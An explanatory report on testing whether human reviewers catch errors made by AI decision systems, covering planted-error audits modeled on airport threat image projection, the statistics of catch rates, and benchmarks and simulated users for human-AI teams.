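Her general claim is too strong. In Dane County, showing judges a risk score raised their agreement with it by less than six percentage points, so a person can see an output and still decide much as before. The tower supports her claim better, because an agent can dismiss a false alert but can't review a stretch of border that produced no alert. The department's reason also seems beside the point, because an output can be a principal basis for an action even if the agency does not rely on it fully.

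They also disagree about which action counts. If the arrest counts, the agent's own observations may matter more than the alert. If sending armed agents toward someone already has a significant effect on that person's rights, the alert looks like a principal basis for that action. An auditor could show how much the department relies on the tower by measuring how often agents go to places without an alert and how often they ignore one. Lawyers would still have to decide which action the memorandum covers.

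### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

Ben Green, a US researcher on government algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), by Green, examined 41 policies. In Crick's summary, the policies often assume that people can do things that evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and so give false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. An agency might justify adopting a poor fraud model by saying that an officer will catch its mistakes, then blame the officer when that fails. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar illusion of control, in which reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

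*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Green's alternative, which puts the burden on the institution. An agency would have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. If the justification depended on officers catching errors, the agency would need evidence that they do.

One reply is that reviewers have uses other than correcting errors. Crick cites *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Crootof and colleagues, which points out that people in these systems may also be there to justify decisions or be accountable for them. A claimant can ask a named officer for reasons, and can appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision. The person hearing the appeal may also learn information that neither the model nor the first officer had, such as why two payslips don't match.

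But an appeal helps only people who know about the decision and contest it. In Los Angeles debt cases, only 6 percent of defendants respond to the lawsuit. If the benefits office wrongly stopped 98 payments and claimants appealed at that rate, about six would have their cases reviewed again. Helping those few is a good reason to keep a route of appeal, but it does not answer Green's objection to approving a poor model because people will review its decisions.

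## Running an audit with planted errors

An agency that adopts a fraud model on the assumption that officers will catch its mistakes should test whether they do. Planting 60 errors among claims with known answers is much faster than finding 60 errors the model made itself. If 2 percent of the model's recommendations are wrong, someone would have to check about 3,000 claims independently to find that many, which would take 1,500 hours at half an hour per claim. Airports have used similar planted tests on their security staff since at least 2005.

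### Fake weapons in real X-rays

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the security officer (the screener) presses a button to report a weapon, the software immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fake removed; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes another message, shown when a screener misses a fake.

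Airports use TIP partly to keep screeners alert, because real weapons are rare and people are worse at spotting things they seldom see. Airports also use it to score screeners. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), EU rules mean that screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they find too few of the fake threats.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The threat image projection (TIP) software added a fake to 2.9 percent of bags. They compared screeners' TIP scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. Screeners caught the item in 79 percent of the tests. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation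 higher had about 46 percent higher odds of catching the item, roughly the difference between catching 79 and 85 percent. An earlier study had found a moderate link in one set of data and none in another.

TIP scores therefore help identify better screeners, but they overstate how many real weapons people would find. Screeners did better on the fakes than in the covert tests, probably because some fakes are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 TIP images and judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons.

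TIP scores also ignore false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100 percent. The X-ray machines in Buser's study had no automated explosive detection, so screeners had no advice to accept or reject. The study supports using planted items to measure how well people search, but it is not direct evidence about automation bias.

### The decision and the standard of success

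Imagine a benefits agency with 100 officers. Its model flags claims that look fraudulent, and an officer decides whether to pay each claim or hold it for investigation. The model is wrong on 2 percent of claims, counting both false flags and missed frauds. The auditor first writes down the audit's scope, which is the officer's decision and not the later investigation, and what result would count as success.

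If the agency wants officers to correct at least 80 percent of the model's errors, it also needs a limit on how often they override correct advice. Suppose the model makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims. Officers who correct 15 of those errors, or 75 percent, cancel that gain if they also wrongly override 15 of the 980 correct recommendations, or about 1.5 percent. The agency might set a different limit if it considers stopping an honest person's payment worse than paying a fraudulent claim.

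### Who sees what, and when

Next, the auditor maps the process. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording the task, what the AI system does, who uses it and what authority they have, along with similar details about the people who oversee the work. They filled it in for four kinds of work, including air traffic control and hiring. The hiring example showed that two people responsible for oversight might each leave a problem to the other.

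In the invented agency, the map might show that officers see the flag before they open the file, and that they need a supervisor's approval to pay a flagged claim. The auditor should also ask officers what happens in practice. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. Planted errors in those offices would have measured the effect of the managers' instructions as much as the advisers' judgment.

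### Ground truth and unaided answers

The auditor then needs claims with known answers. Two experienced reviewers separately examine a set of closed claims without seeing the model's output or the original decision, and the auditor keeps the claims they agree on. Removing disputed claims makes the test somewhat easier than ordinary work, so the audit report should give the number removed. Reviewers cannot establish answers to some questions this way. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

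Some officers should decide the same claims without the model. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, recommends periodic tests of this kind. If unaided officers also get a quarter of the claims wrong, the model's bad advice may have done little harm. To calculate RAIR and RSR, the auditor could instead ask the officers under test to answer a sample of claims before seeing the model's advice.

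### Choosing the errors

The agency could put false flags on real claims, much as TIP puts fake guns in images of real bags. A safer design is to disguise closed claims and place them in officers' queues as if they were new. Some checked-baggage systems do something similar, inserting a complete stored image of a bag between the images of real ones. Buser and colleagues note that airports can check these images for realism beforehand and include harmless bags to measure false alarms.

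The audit uses 60 files with wrong advice. Thirty are honest claims with a false flag, which test for commission errors. The other 30 are confirmed frauds with the flag removed, which test for omission errors, since officers can't make those on flagged claims. Most confirmed frauds will be ones the model flagged, so the auditor should also look for frauds that the model missed and that were found through tip-offs or random checks.

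Another 60 files carry correct advice and match the first set in difficulty and type of claim. They show whether officers can tell good advice from bad or just reject a lot of advice. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44 percent of planted errors and 10 percent of correct ratings. Had they disagreed with 44 percent of both, the results would have shown no ability to spot errors. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after seeing a planted error, so an audit should score the officer's decision and not just whether the officer expressed doubt.

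A high fraud score on a spotless file would be an unconvincing planted error. The auditor can make errors more realistic by studying mistakes that appeals and investigations have exposed, then reproducing them in similar files. If the model often misreads the irregular income of self-employed people, some of the planted false flags should be on their claims. Even these errors may be too easy to catch, because the mistakes that come to light are probably the more noticeable ones.

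Planting too many errors would make officers more suspicious than usual. Suppose the agency picks 12 officers at random, each of whom decides 20 claims a day. In five weeks they decide 6,000 real claims. Adding 60 files with wrong advice raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2 to about 3 percent. Each officer receives about two test files a week, one with wrong advice and one with correct advice.

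### What 45 out of 60 means

Suppose the audit produces these results:

| Test files | Number | Correct decisions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claims with a false flag | 30 | 27 | 90% | 74–97% |
| Frauds with the flag removed | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| All planted errors | 60 | 45 | 75% | 63–84% |
| Files with correct advice | 60 | 54 | 90% | 80–95% |

The interval for all planted errors, 63 to 84 percent, includes the agency's target of 80 percent, so the auditor cannot tell whether officers meet it. At the same catch rate, the audit would need about 290 planted errors for the whole interval to fall below 80 percent. The separate rates are more useful because they suggest that officers rarely trust false flags but often miss unflagged fraud.

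If unaided officers got 54 of the 60 claims with planted errors right, or 90 percent, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The other 10 points of error reflect the difficulty of the claims. With samples this small, the true effect of the advice could be from about 2 to 28 points.

Officers also rejected correct advice in 6 of 60 files, or 10 percent, far above the limit of 1.5 percent. At that rate, they would introduce 98 errors per 1,000 claims while correcting only 15. But the auditor picked these files to resemble the model's mistakes, so officers probably override correct advice less often on routine claims. The auditor can measure this by checking every override among the 6,000 real claims. If 60 of those overrides were wrong, officers rejected correct advice about 1 percent of the time.

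All the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. They treat the 60 planted errors as independent, but each officer judged five of them, and a careless officer is likely to miss several. A total of 45 could mean that all 12 officers miss some errors, or that nine catch everything and three catch nothing. A standard correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of errors per officer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same officer. If ρ is 0.1, the 60 errors provide as much information as 43 independent ones, and the interval widens to 60 to 86 percent. If each officer catches all of their errors or none, ρ is 1, so the audit has only 12 independent results and the interval runs from 47 to 91 percent. Testing more officers therefore narrows the interval more than giving the same officers more errors.

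Like override logs, the time spent on each file is weak evidence of careful checking, but it is useful for studying workload. The auditor could give a randomly chosen half of the officers fewer claims per day and see whether they catch more of the planted errors.

### Protecting claimants and staff

The main reason to test benefits officers with disguised closed files is that an officer who acts on a false flag in a live case could stop a real person's rent money. Security screening tests don't carry a similar risk, because missing a fake gun puts nobody in danger. Even closed files need safeguards, since an officer with doubts may telephone the claimant or refer the case for investigation. The agency should change names and contact details, have a colleague answer the telephone number in the file, and give the managers of the payments and investigation teams a confidential list of test files.

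Sometimes the audit has to use a live claim, for example if officers normally interview claimants in person. The agency should then hold the officer's decision until it has revealed the planted error and the officer has decided again with the correct advice. It should also delete the false flag so that the next model is not trained on it. The EDPS checklist recommends regular "anomaly injections", but only where they do not affect individuals or harm operators' performance.

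Planted errors could harm performance by teaching staff that every error is a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through threat image projection (TIP) may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it added nothing. Similarly, an officer who questions a flag and sees no test message might decide that the flag was right. Showing officers some real errors that their colleagues caught could help prevent this.

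Asking for an officer's consent just before a test would reveal the test. The agency can instead announce that test files will appear during the year, explain what it will do with the results and agree on the terms with staff representatives. The screeners in Buser's study knew that TIP was monitoring them. The announcement may make officers more careful than usual, in which case a catch rate of 75 percent would overstate their normal performance. The auditor can check for this by comparing overrides and time per claim before and after the announcement. Running tests all year should also help, since few people stay unusually careful for that long.

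An employer may also be tempted to rank its officers by their scores, but five planted errors each are far too few. The reliability of a score is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences instead of chance. In the first six months of Buser's study, a screener had to see 93 fakes for a reliability of 0.7. By the last six months the figure was 189, because average scores had risen and screeners differed less. The effect of a longer or shorter test follows a standard formula:

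r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the original reliability, k is the new number of items divided by the old number, and r₂ is the new reliability. Cutting the test from 93 items to five reduces reliability from 0.7 to about 0.11. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for an individual. Unless the agency's officers differ from one another much more than the screeners did, disciplining them on these results would mostly punish them for bad luck.

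Poor results may also be the fault of management. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, sent people automated demands to repay welfare benefits. The EDPS reports that many employees processed the notices without proper review, under targets that put volume before accuracy. An audit with planted errors would have given those employees very low scores without revealing the cause. The EDPS advises in its checklist that failures should trigger "systemic reviews, not scapegoating", so auditors should report how much time officers had and whether they could override the model without a supervisor's approval.

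### Repeating the audit

A new version of the model may make different mistakes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, found that stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but people were worse at catching the ones that remained. An agency that improved its model and reused its old planted errors could conclude that officers were still catching most mistakes when they were missing the new, subtler ones. The EDPS checklist recommends reviewing oversight arrangements after each update, partly because a system change can make staff training obsolete.

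Each audit should include some new test files, even if the model has not changed. Scores at Buser's airport rose over four years, although the airport replaced at least 10 percent of its TIP images every year. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images.

Small audits are also poor at detecting change. If officers catch 45 of 60 errors this year and 51 of 60 next year, the improvement from 75 to 85 percent could easily be due to chance. The agency would need about 250 planted errors in each audit to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and more once it accounts for each officer contributing several results. It could combine several months of tests before comparing versions of the model.

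### Which of these steps has anyone tested?

Official guidance already recommends parts of this procedure. The EDPS checklist calls for planted anomalies, tests without the system, and records of how accurately and quickly staff respond. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful, but it doesn't explain how to run one. Neither document reports a trial of its advice, and the EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, not a formal compliance test.

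Others have called for similar tests without setting out a full method. An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the EU should require a test of human oversight for each high-risk use of AI, but Article 14 of the AI Act does not require one. Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that audits of anti-fraud systems should examine how staff use the risk scores as well as whether the model is accurate.

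Researchers have tested parts of this procedure. Medical experiments showed that planted errors can reveal over-reliance, and Buser and colleagues showed that scores on planted items can predict performance on real ones. Liu's stress test combines several of these steps but still needs a trial planned in advance. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure in a working benefits agency. Such a trial would need to compare officers' scores on test files with how often they catch the model's own errors, as Buser and colleagues did with covert tests.

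Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside AI companies, and propose a standard for disclosing how far the companies have handed review and decisions over to AI. A company could also use planted errors to measure how many problems its reviewers catch, since the share of activity they review does not show this.

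## Why there are few accepted benchmarks

An agency that audits its officers by planting errors in their files may find that they catch 75 percent of them, but it cannot tell whether that is a good result because no other agency has tested its officers on the same files. A benchmark, a standard test that many organizations can run, would let agencies compare their results. AI developers routinely use benchmarks to rank models, but few exist for human-AI teams.

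A benchmark needs fixed tasks, comparable scores and cheap repetition, which are fairly easy to achieve when a model takes the test alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) put 396 multiple-choice questions to two language models and collected 50 answers to each question, which took only computing time. To test people working with the same models, they recruited 650 workers for their main study and paid each $5 plus ten cents per right answer. Anyone who wants to repeat that test with a newer model has to recruit people again.

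### How people upset a standard test

When a benchmark involves people, scores depend on who takes part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play customers in tau-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests such as returning an order. The agent completed 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent and the pool of tasks were the same, so a developer could raise the agent's score by several points by recruiting different people.

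Suitable participants may also be too expensive. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who run experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do. One had recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size that gives AI to half of its participants has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. That is close to the average gain from AI in Vaccaro and colleagues' pooled results, so the study could probably show whether AI helps, but it could not rank two similar models.

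Participants also learn between tests. An officer who has seen a planted error may recognize it next time, whereas a model can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering it. People are getting better at using AI in general, too. One of Paskov's interviewees pointed out that the same group tested six months later will know more about language models, so a higher score might have nothing to do with the new model.

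The AI's errors change with each version, sometimes without notice. One team in Paskov's interviews found that a public model had begun to refuse more requests while they were preparing their study, although its name had not changed. A benchmark could avoid this by recording an AI's advice once and showing it to every participant. Scores would then be comparable from year to year, but they would eventually measure how people respond to an AI that is no longer in use.

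People can disagree about the right answer to a benchmark task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people act as customers on 165 tau-bench tasks, then compared the automatic pass-or-fail scores with the customers' own verdicts. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 percent of the conversations scored as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those scored as successes. The customers are not necessarily right, since an agent can sound as if it has made a booking when it has not. In a benefits office, the right answer may not be known until months later, after an investigation or an appeal. Benchmark designers therefore tend to choose questions that have an answer key, which leaves out many of the decisions that most need an audit.

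### Coding problems that need both partners

Researchers sometimes call a human-AI team a centaur. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark of 45 problem templates designed so that neither a person nor an AI can solve them alone. The templates are hard for AI because they leave requirements vague or put them in diagrams, and they include enough repetitive work to slow down a person coding by hand. The 45 participants were students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted four problems, two with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot and two without, with up to an hour per problem.

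| Who did the work | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% |
| AI, with a researcher fixing procedural failures only | 2.89% |
| Person alone | 18.89% |
| Person with AI | 31.11% |

Participants solved the problem in 17 of 90 attempts without the AI and 28 of 90 with it, a statistically significant gain. The comparison with the AI alone is less informative because the researchers kept a template only if a baseline model solved no more than 5 percent of its test versions and other leading models no more than 10 percent. The AI's low score therefore follows from how they chose the problems. CentaurEval shows that complementarity is possible on problems selected to require it, but it does not measure how often complementarity occurs in ordinary programming.

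The researchers tested models available in July 2025, and they expect AI to solve some of these problems alone as it improves. Someone will then have to replace those problems, and scores on the new set will not be comparable with the old ones.

CentaurEval measures only team performance. Hidden tests check the finished program, so the score does not show whether a participant accepted faulty code from Copilot or rejected good code. In a questionnaire, 51 percent of participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, but the benchmark does not measure how often such proposals were wrong or whether participants noticed.

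### Exam questions turned into conversations

ChatBench takes its questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Participants answered some questions alone and others after a conversation with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers randomly chose some participants to answer both before and after each conversation, as in the two-step design.

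When the models answered alone, GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if people answered before using the model. An organization that compared only the models' solo scores would greatly overestimate how much better people would do with GPT-4o than with Llama.

Much of the difference arose in the conversations. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given the person the correct answer in 36 percent of them. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left something out. An audit that assumed everyone received the model's usual advice would wrongly count most of these failures as under-reliance.

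ChatBench mainly measures team performance, but it comes closer than CentaurEval to measuring over-reliance. When people answered before talking to the AI, 54 percent of their wrong answers became right after the conversation and 10 percent of their right answers became wrong. These figures include questions on which the AI agreed with the person's first answer or gave no answer, so they are not RAIR and RSR. The published dataset contains the conversations, so a researcher could pick out those with wrong advice and calculate both.

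### Medical decisions by the public

The gap between a model's knowledge and its users' decisions can be much wider. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would.

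The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent and 44.2 percent of cases, respectively, no better than the comparison group. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time. A company that tested its chatbot on medical questions or with simulated patients would have expected much better results than real people got.

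This experiment also measured team performance. People often left out symptoms or did not follow correct suggestions, so over-reliance was probably not the main problem. A benchmark that counted only the acceptance of wrong advice would have missed most of what went wrong.

### Work-sample tests of AI use

An employer may want to test the person instead of the model. To find out how well a job candidate works with AI, the employer has to allow AI in the test, but a candidate who pastes in the task and submits the reply may pass without contributing anything. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call the success rate of the best such shortcut the AI floor, c. If F is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of the task, and anyone who can't do it takes the shortcut, the chance of passing is

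P = c + (1 − c) × F

With a floor of 0.5, a candidate with no skill passes half the time, and one with a 40 percent chance of doing the human part passes 70 percent of the time. For candidates with an even chance of doing the human part, a question with this floor gives a third as much information as one with no floor, so the test needs three times as many questions.

Test designers can estimate the floor, the pass rate from shortcuts alone, before anyone sits the test by trying shortcuts repeatedly on the model that candidates will use. But small changes can move the floor. On one task, the model made a mistake that would expose copiers in nine out of ten runs, and adding six facts to the materials reduced that to four out of ten. Of 16 questions, ten seemed safe against simple copying, but only three of those resisted every shortcut the researchers tried. Showing that a floor is below 10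 percent takes 29 runs without a pass, and designers have to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

This test is designed to measure over-reliance directly in one of its six areas. Software plants errors in the AI's draft, and the candidate has to correct them while leaving true statements alone. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, combines the two results in one score:

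d′ = z(share of errors corrected) − z(share of true statements changed)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The officers in the earlier audit, who caught 75 percent of planted errors and rejected 10 percent of correct advice, would score about 2. Officers who rejected 75 percent of both wrong and correct advice would score zero.

The published evidence comes from simulated candidates. Of 155 runs that copied the AI's answer, only one passed, which is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown that real candidates' scores predict how well they check AI at work. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test commercially. They keep the questions secret so that candidates cannot prepare answers, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking the questions.

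### The case for testing teams

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should make much more use of tests in which people and AI solve tasks together. Tests of AI alone encourage developers to build systems that replace people, and cannot directly measure qualities such as helpfulness. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes team performance Y as a function of the computing budget K and the minutes of human time L:

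Y = f(K, L)

Suppose benefits officers using a fraud model decide 81 percent of claims correctly when they spend five minutes per file and 84 percent when they spend ten. A manager can then weigh three more correct decisions per 100 claims against 500 more minutes of work. But accuracy can hide over-reliance, because a better model raises the accuracy even of an officer who accepts all of its recommendations.

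Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Position*, add that the most accurate model may not be the best partner, because people can struggle to predict when a complex model will fail. They would keep tests of AI alone and propose three tiers of evaluation:

1. Developers test the model by itself to screen its basic abilities, which is fast and cheap.
2. They test it with substitutes for people, such as simulated users, while they are still changing the design.
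3. They test it with real participants when it is close to deployment, or when nobody knows how well teams perform in a new field.

Their list of measures includes appropriate reliance. For systems that advise a human decision-maker, they would prioritize the quality of overrides, which is closer to what an auditor needs than overall accuracy is.

The most obvious objection is cost. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit volunteers online, and that most versions of a model would never need the third tier. This would work for tasks that volunteers can do, but it would do little for an audit of radiologists or benefits officers, whose time is expensive wherever the test takes place.

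Others object that studying people is outside the scope of AI research. Kulveit and colleagues answer that working well with people poses its own technical problems, such as building AI that adapts to its partner. On their project page, Haupt and Brynjolfsson also blame habit, because AI researchers since Alan Turing have often judged a machine by whether it can pass for a person, and many have little experience designing experiments on people.

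Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, might argue that they already have suitable methods. Kulveit and colleagues accept that questionnaires on trust and mental workload are well tested, but say these methods cannot handle hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries to a public ranking. That is a good reply for a developer who wants to rank models, but an agency that wants to test 12 officers could use the existing methods now.

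Human-factors researchers have not produced a standard benchmark either. Hora de Carvalho (2024) proposed measures for one in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, but described the benchmark as hypothetical. According to the paper, standardization is hard because human-automation systems depend so much on context and complex human behavior.

### Simulated users as a cheap substitute

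If a language model could simulate the benefits officer, a developer could test a new fraud model overnight. But the page on Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project says that no widely trusted human simulators exist yet. The problem is not new. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017), a person tried to identify a secret image by questioning an AI. One version of the AI had been more accurate than another in earlier tests where a bot asked the questions, but that version was no more accurate with human partners.

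Simulators can get overall success rates roughly right. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of them with real customers on the same tasks. After sorting the tasks by difficulty, they found that the agent's success rates with the closest simulator differed from its success rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points between separate groups of people.

However, most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's, and very few were short. Simulators also tended to volunteer more details and complain less. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

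An average that looks right can also hide large errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent's success rate with a simulated user ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent, for an average of 50. With US participants the average was close, at 45.2 percent. But people succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where the simulated user always failed, and only 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time. Part of the first difference may be chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Over the full set of retail tasks, the agent's success rate also varied from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model played the customer.

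Training simulators on real conversations helps. Chang and colleagues' simulator at first greatly overestimated how well people would do, because it did not reproduce their mistakes. After training on part of ChatBench, its predictions for new questions to GPT-4o correlated with people's results at 0.63, up from 0.41. For Llama the correlation reached 0.65, but Llama's own scores correlated with people's results at 0.61, so the simulator added little.

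None of these studies tested whether simulators accept wrong advice as often as people do, which auditors would need to know. Kulveit and colleagues warn, with good reason, that current simulators probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotions and the variety of real users. A language model can read the last file of the day as closely as the first, has no quota to meet and does not fear a supervisor. If it resembles the model giving the advice, it may also accept an error because it would have made the same one, rather than because it trusts a machine too much.

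Telling a simulator to behave like a tired officer may not solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one to act more like the customers they had observed, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. The designer would also have to specify how many errors a tired officer misses, which is what the test is meant to measure. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking holds. For automation bias, that smaller set should include tasks with wrong advice.

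### Institutional obstacles

Researchers can solve some of the technical problems. Paskov's interviewees suggested building shared task libraries, keeping model versions fixed during a study, and measuring participants' skill with AI beforehand. But a well-designed benchmark could still fail to gain acceptance for reasons that have little to do with measurement.

One reason there are few accepted benchmarks is that nobody has the authority to set a passing score. Researchers define over-reliance in several incompatible ways, and laws that require human oversight give no numerical test. Other professions have a method for setting a pass mark, which Peh and colleagues describe but have not yet used. A panel of judges estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would get each question right, and the sum of those chances is the pass mark. If judges thought a barely competent officer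 would catch 90 percent of false flags and 70 percent of unflagged frauds, the pass mark for a test with 30 of each would be 48 out of 60. The officers in the earlier audit caught 45 and would fail. Someone would still have to appoint the judges and persuade agencies to accept the result.

Companies also hold much of the data. Three of the 16 studies covered in Paskov's interviews were not expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons, and only one interviewee worked for an AI company. One interviewee suggested that, because companies often release a product to some customers before others, they could let outside researchers compare the two groups, which would avoid much of the cost of an experiment.

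When companies do publish, they choose what to measure. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), who work for the online freelance marketplace Upwork, built the benchmark in *UpBench* from 322 real jobs on the site. These tasks are more realistic than exam questions, though the researchers chose simple, clearly defined jobs. Experienced freelancers wrote the marking criteria and graded the submitted work. But the grades are for the finished work, so an auditor cannot use them to tell whether a freelancer who worked with AI noticed its mistakes.

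Developers have little reason to create benchmarks for human-AI teams, since customers and investors compare models by how they score alone. OpenAI would gain nothing by advertising that GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. A developer could also raise its score on a team benchmark by making its model's advice more persuasive, provided the advice was usually right. The benchmark could therefore reward automation bias unless it separately reported how people responded to wrong advice.

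### One general benchmark or one for each sector

A general benchmark would be most useful to developers comparing models, and many users would share the work of writing tasks. But to be fair to people from different professions, it has to provide every fact they need. Peh and colleagues do this deliberately, to test the use of AI rather than knowledge of the job. However, a test without outside information, such as a telephone call with the claimant, could underestimate good officers and overestimate people who are merely careful readers.

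The harm an error does also depends on the sector. A hospital might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a cancer, but a benefits agency might not accept as many to catch a case of fraud. A single score would have to give false alarms and missed cases fixed weights, and no choice of weights would suit both organisations.

Sector-specific protocols are therefore a better aim for audits. Airport security already has one, threat image projection, for testing weapon detection. It covers one narrow task on similar machines, and regulators can require airports to take part. Sectors without a strong regulator would find it harder to introduce such a test, and small sectors might not be able to afford it.

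For benefits agencies, a national body could keep a set of closed claims with known answers, add new errors as models change, and share the set with several agencies. If five agencies each tested their officers on 60 planted errors, the 300 results would be enough to estimate a typical catch rate fairly closely, but not to rank the agencies. Each agency would also have to report how often its officers rejected correct advice, how experienced those officers were, and how often its own model was wrong.
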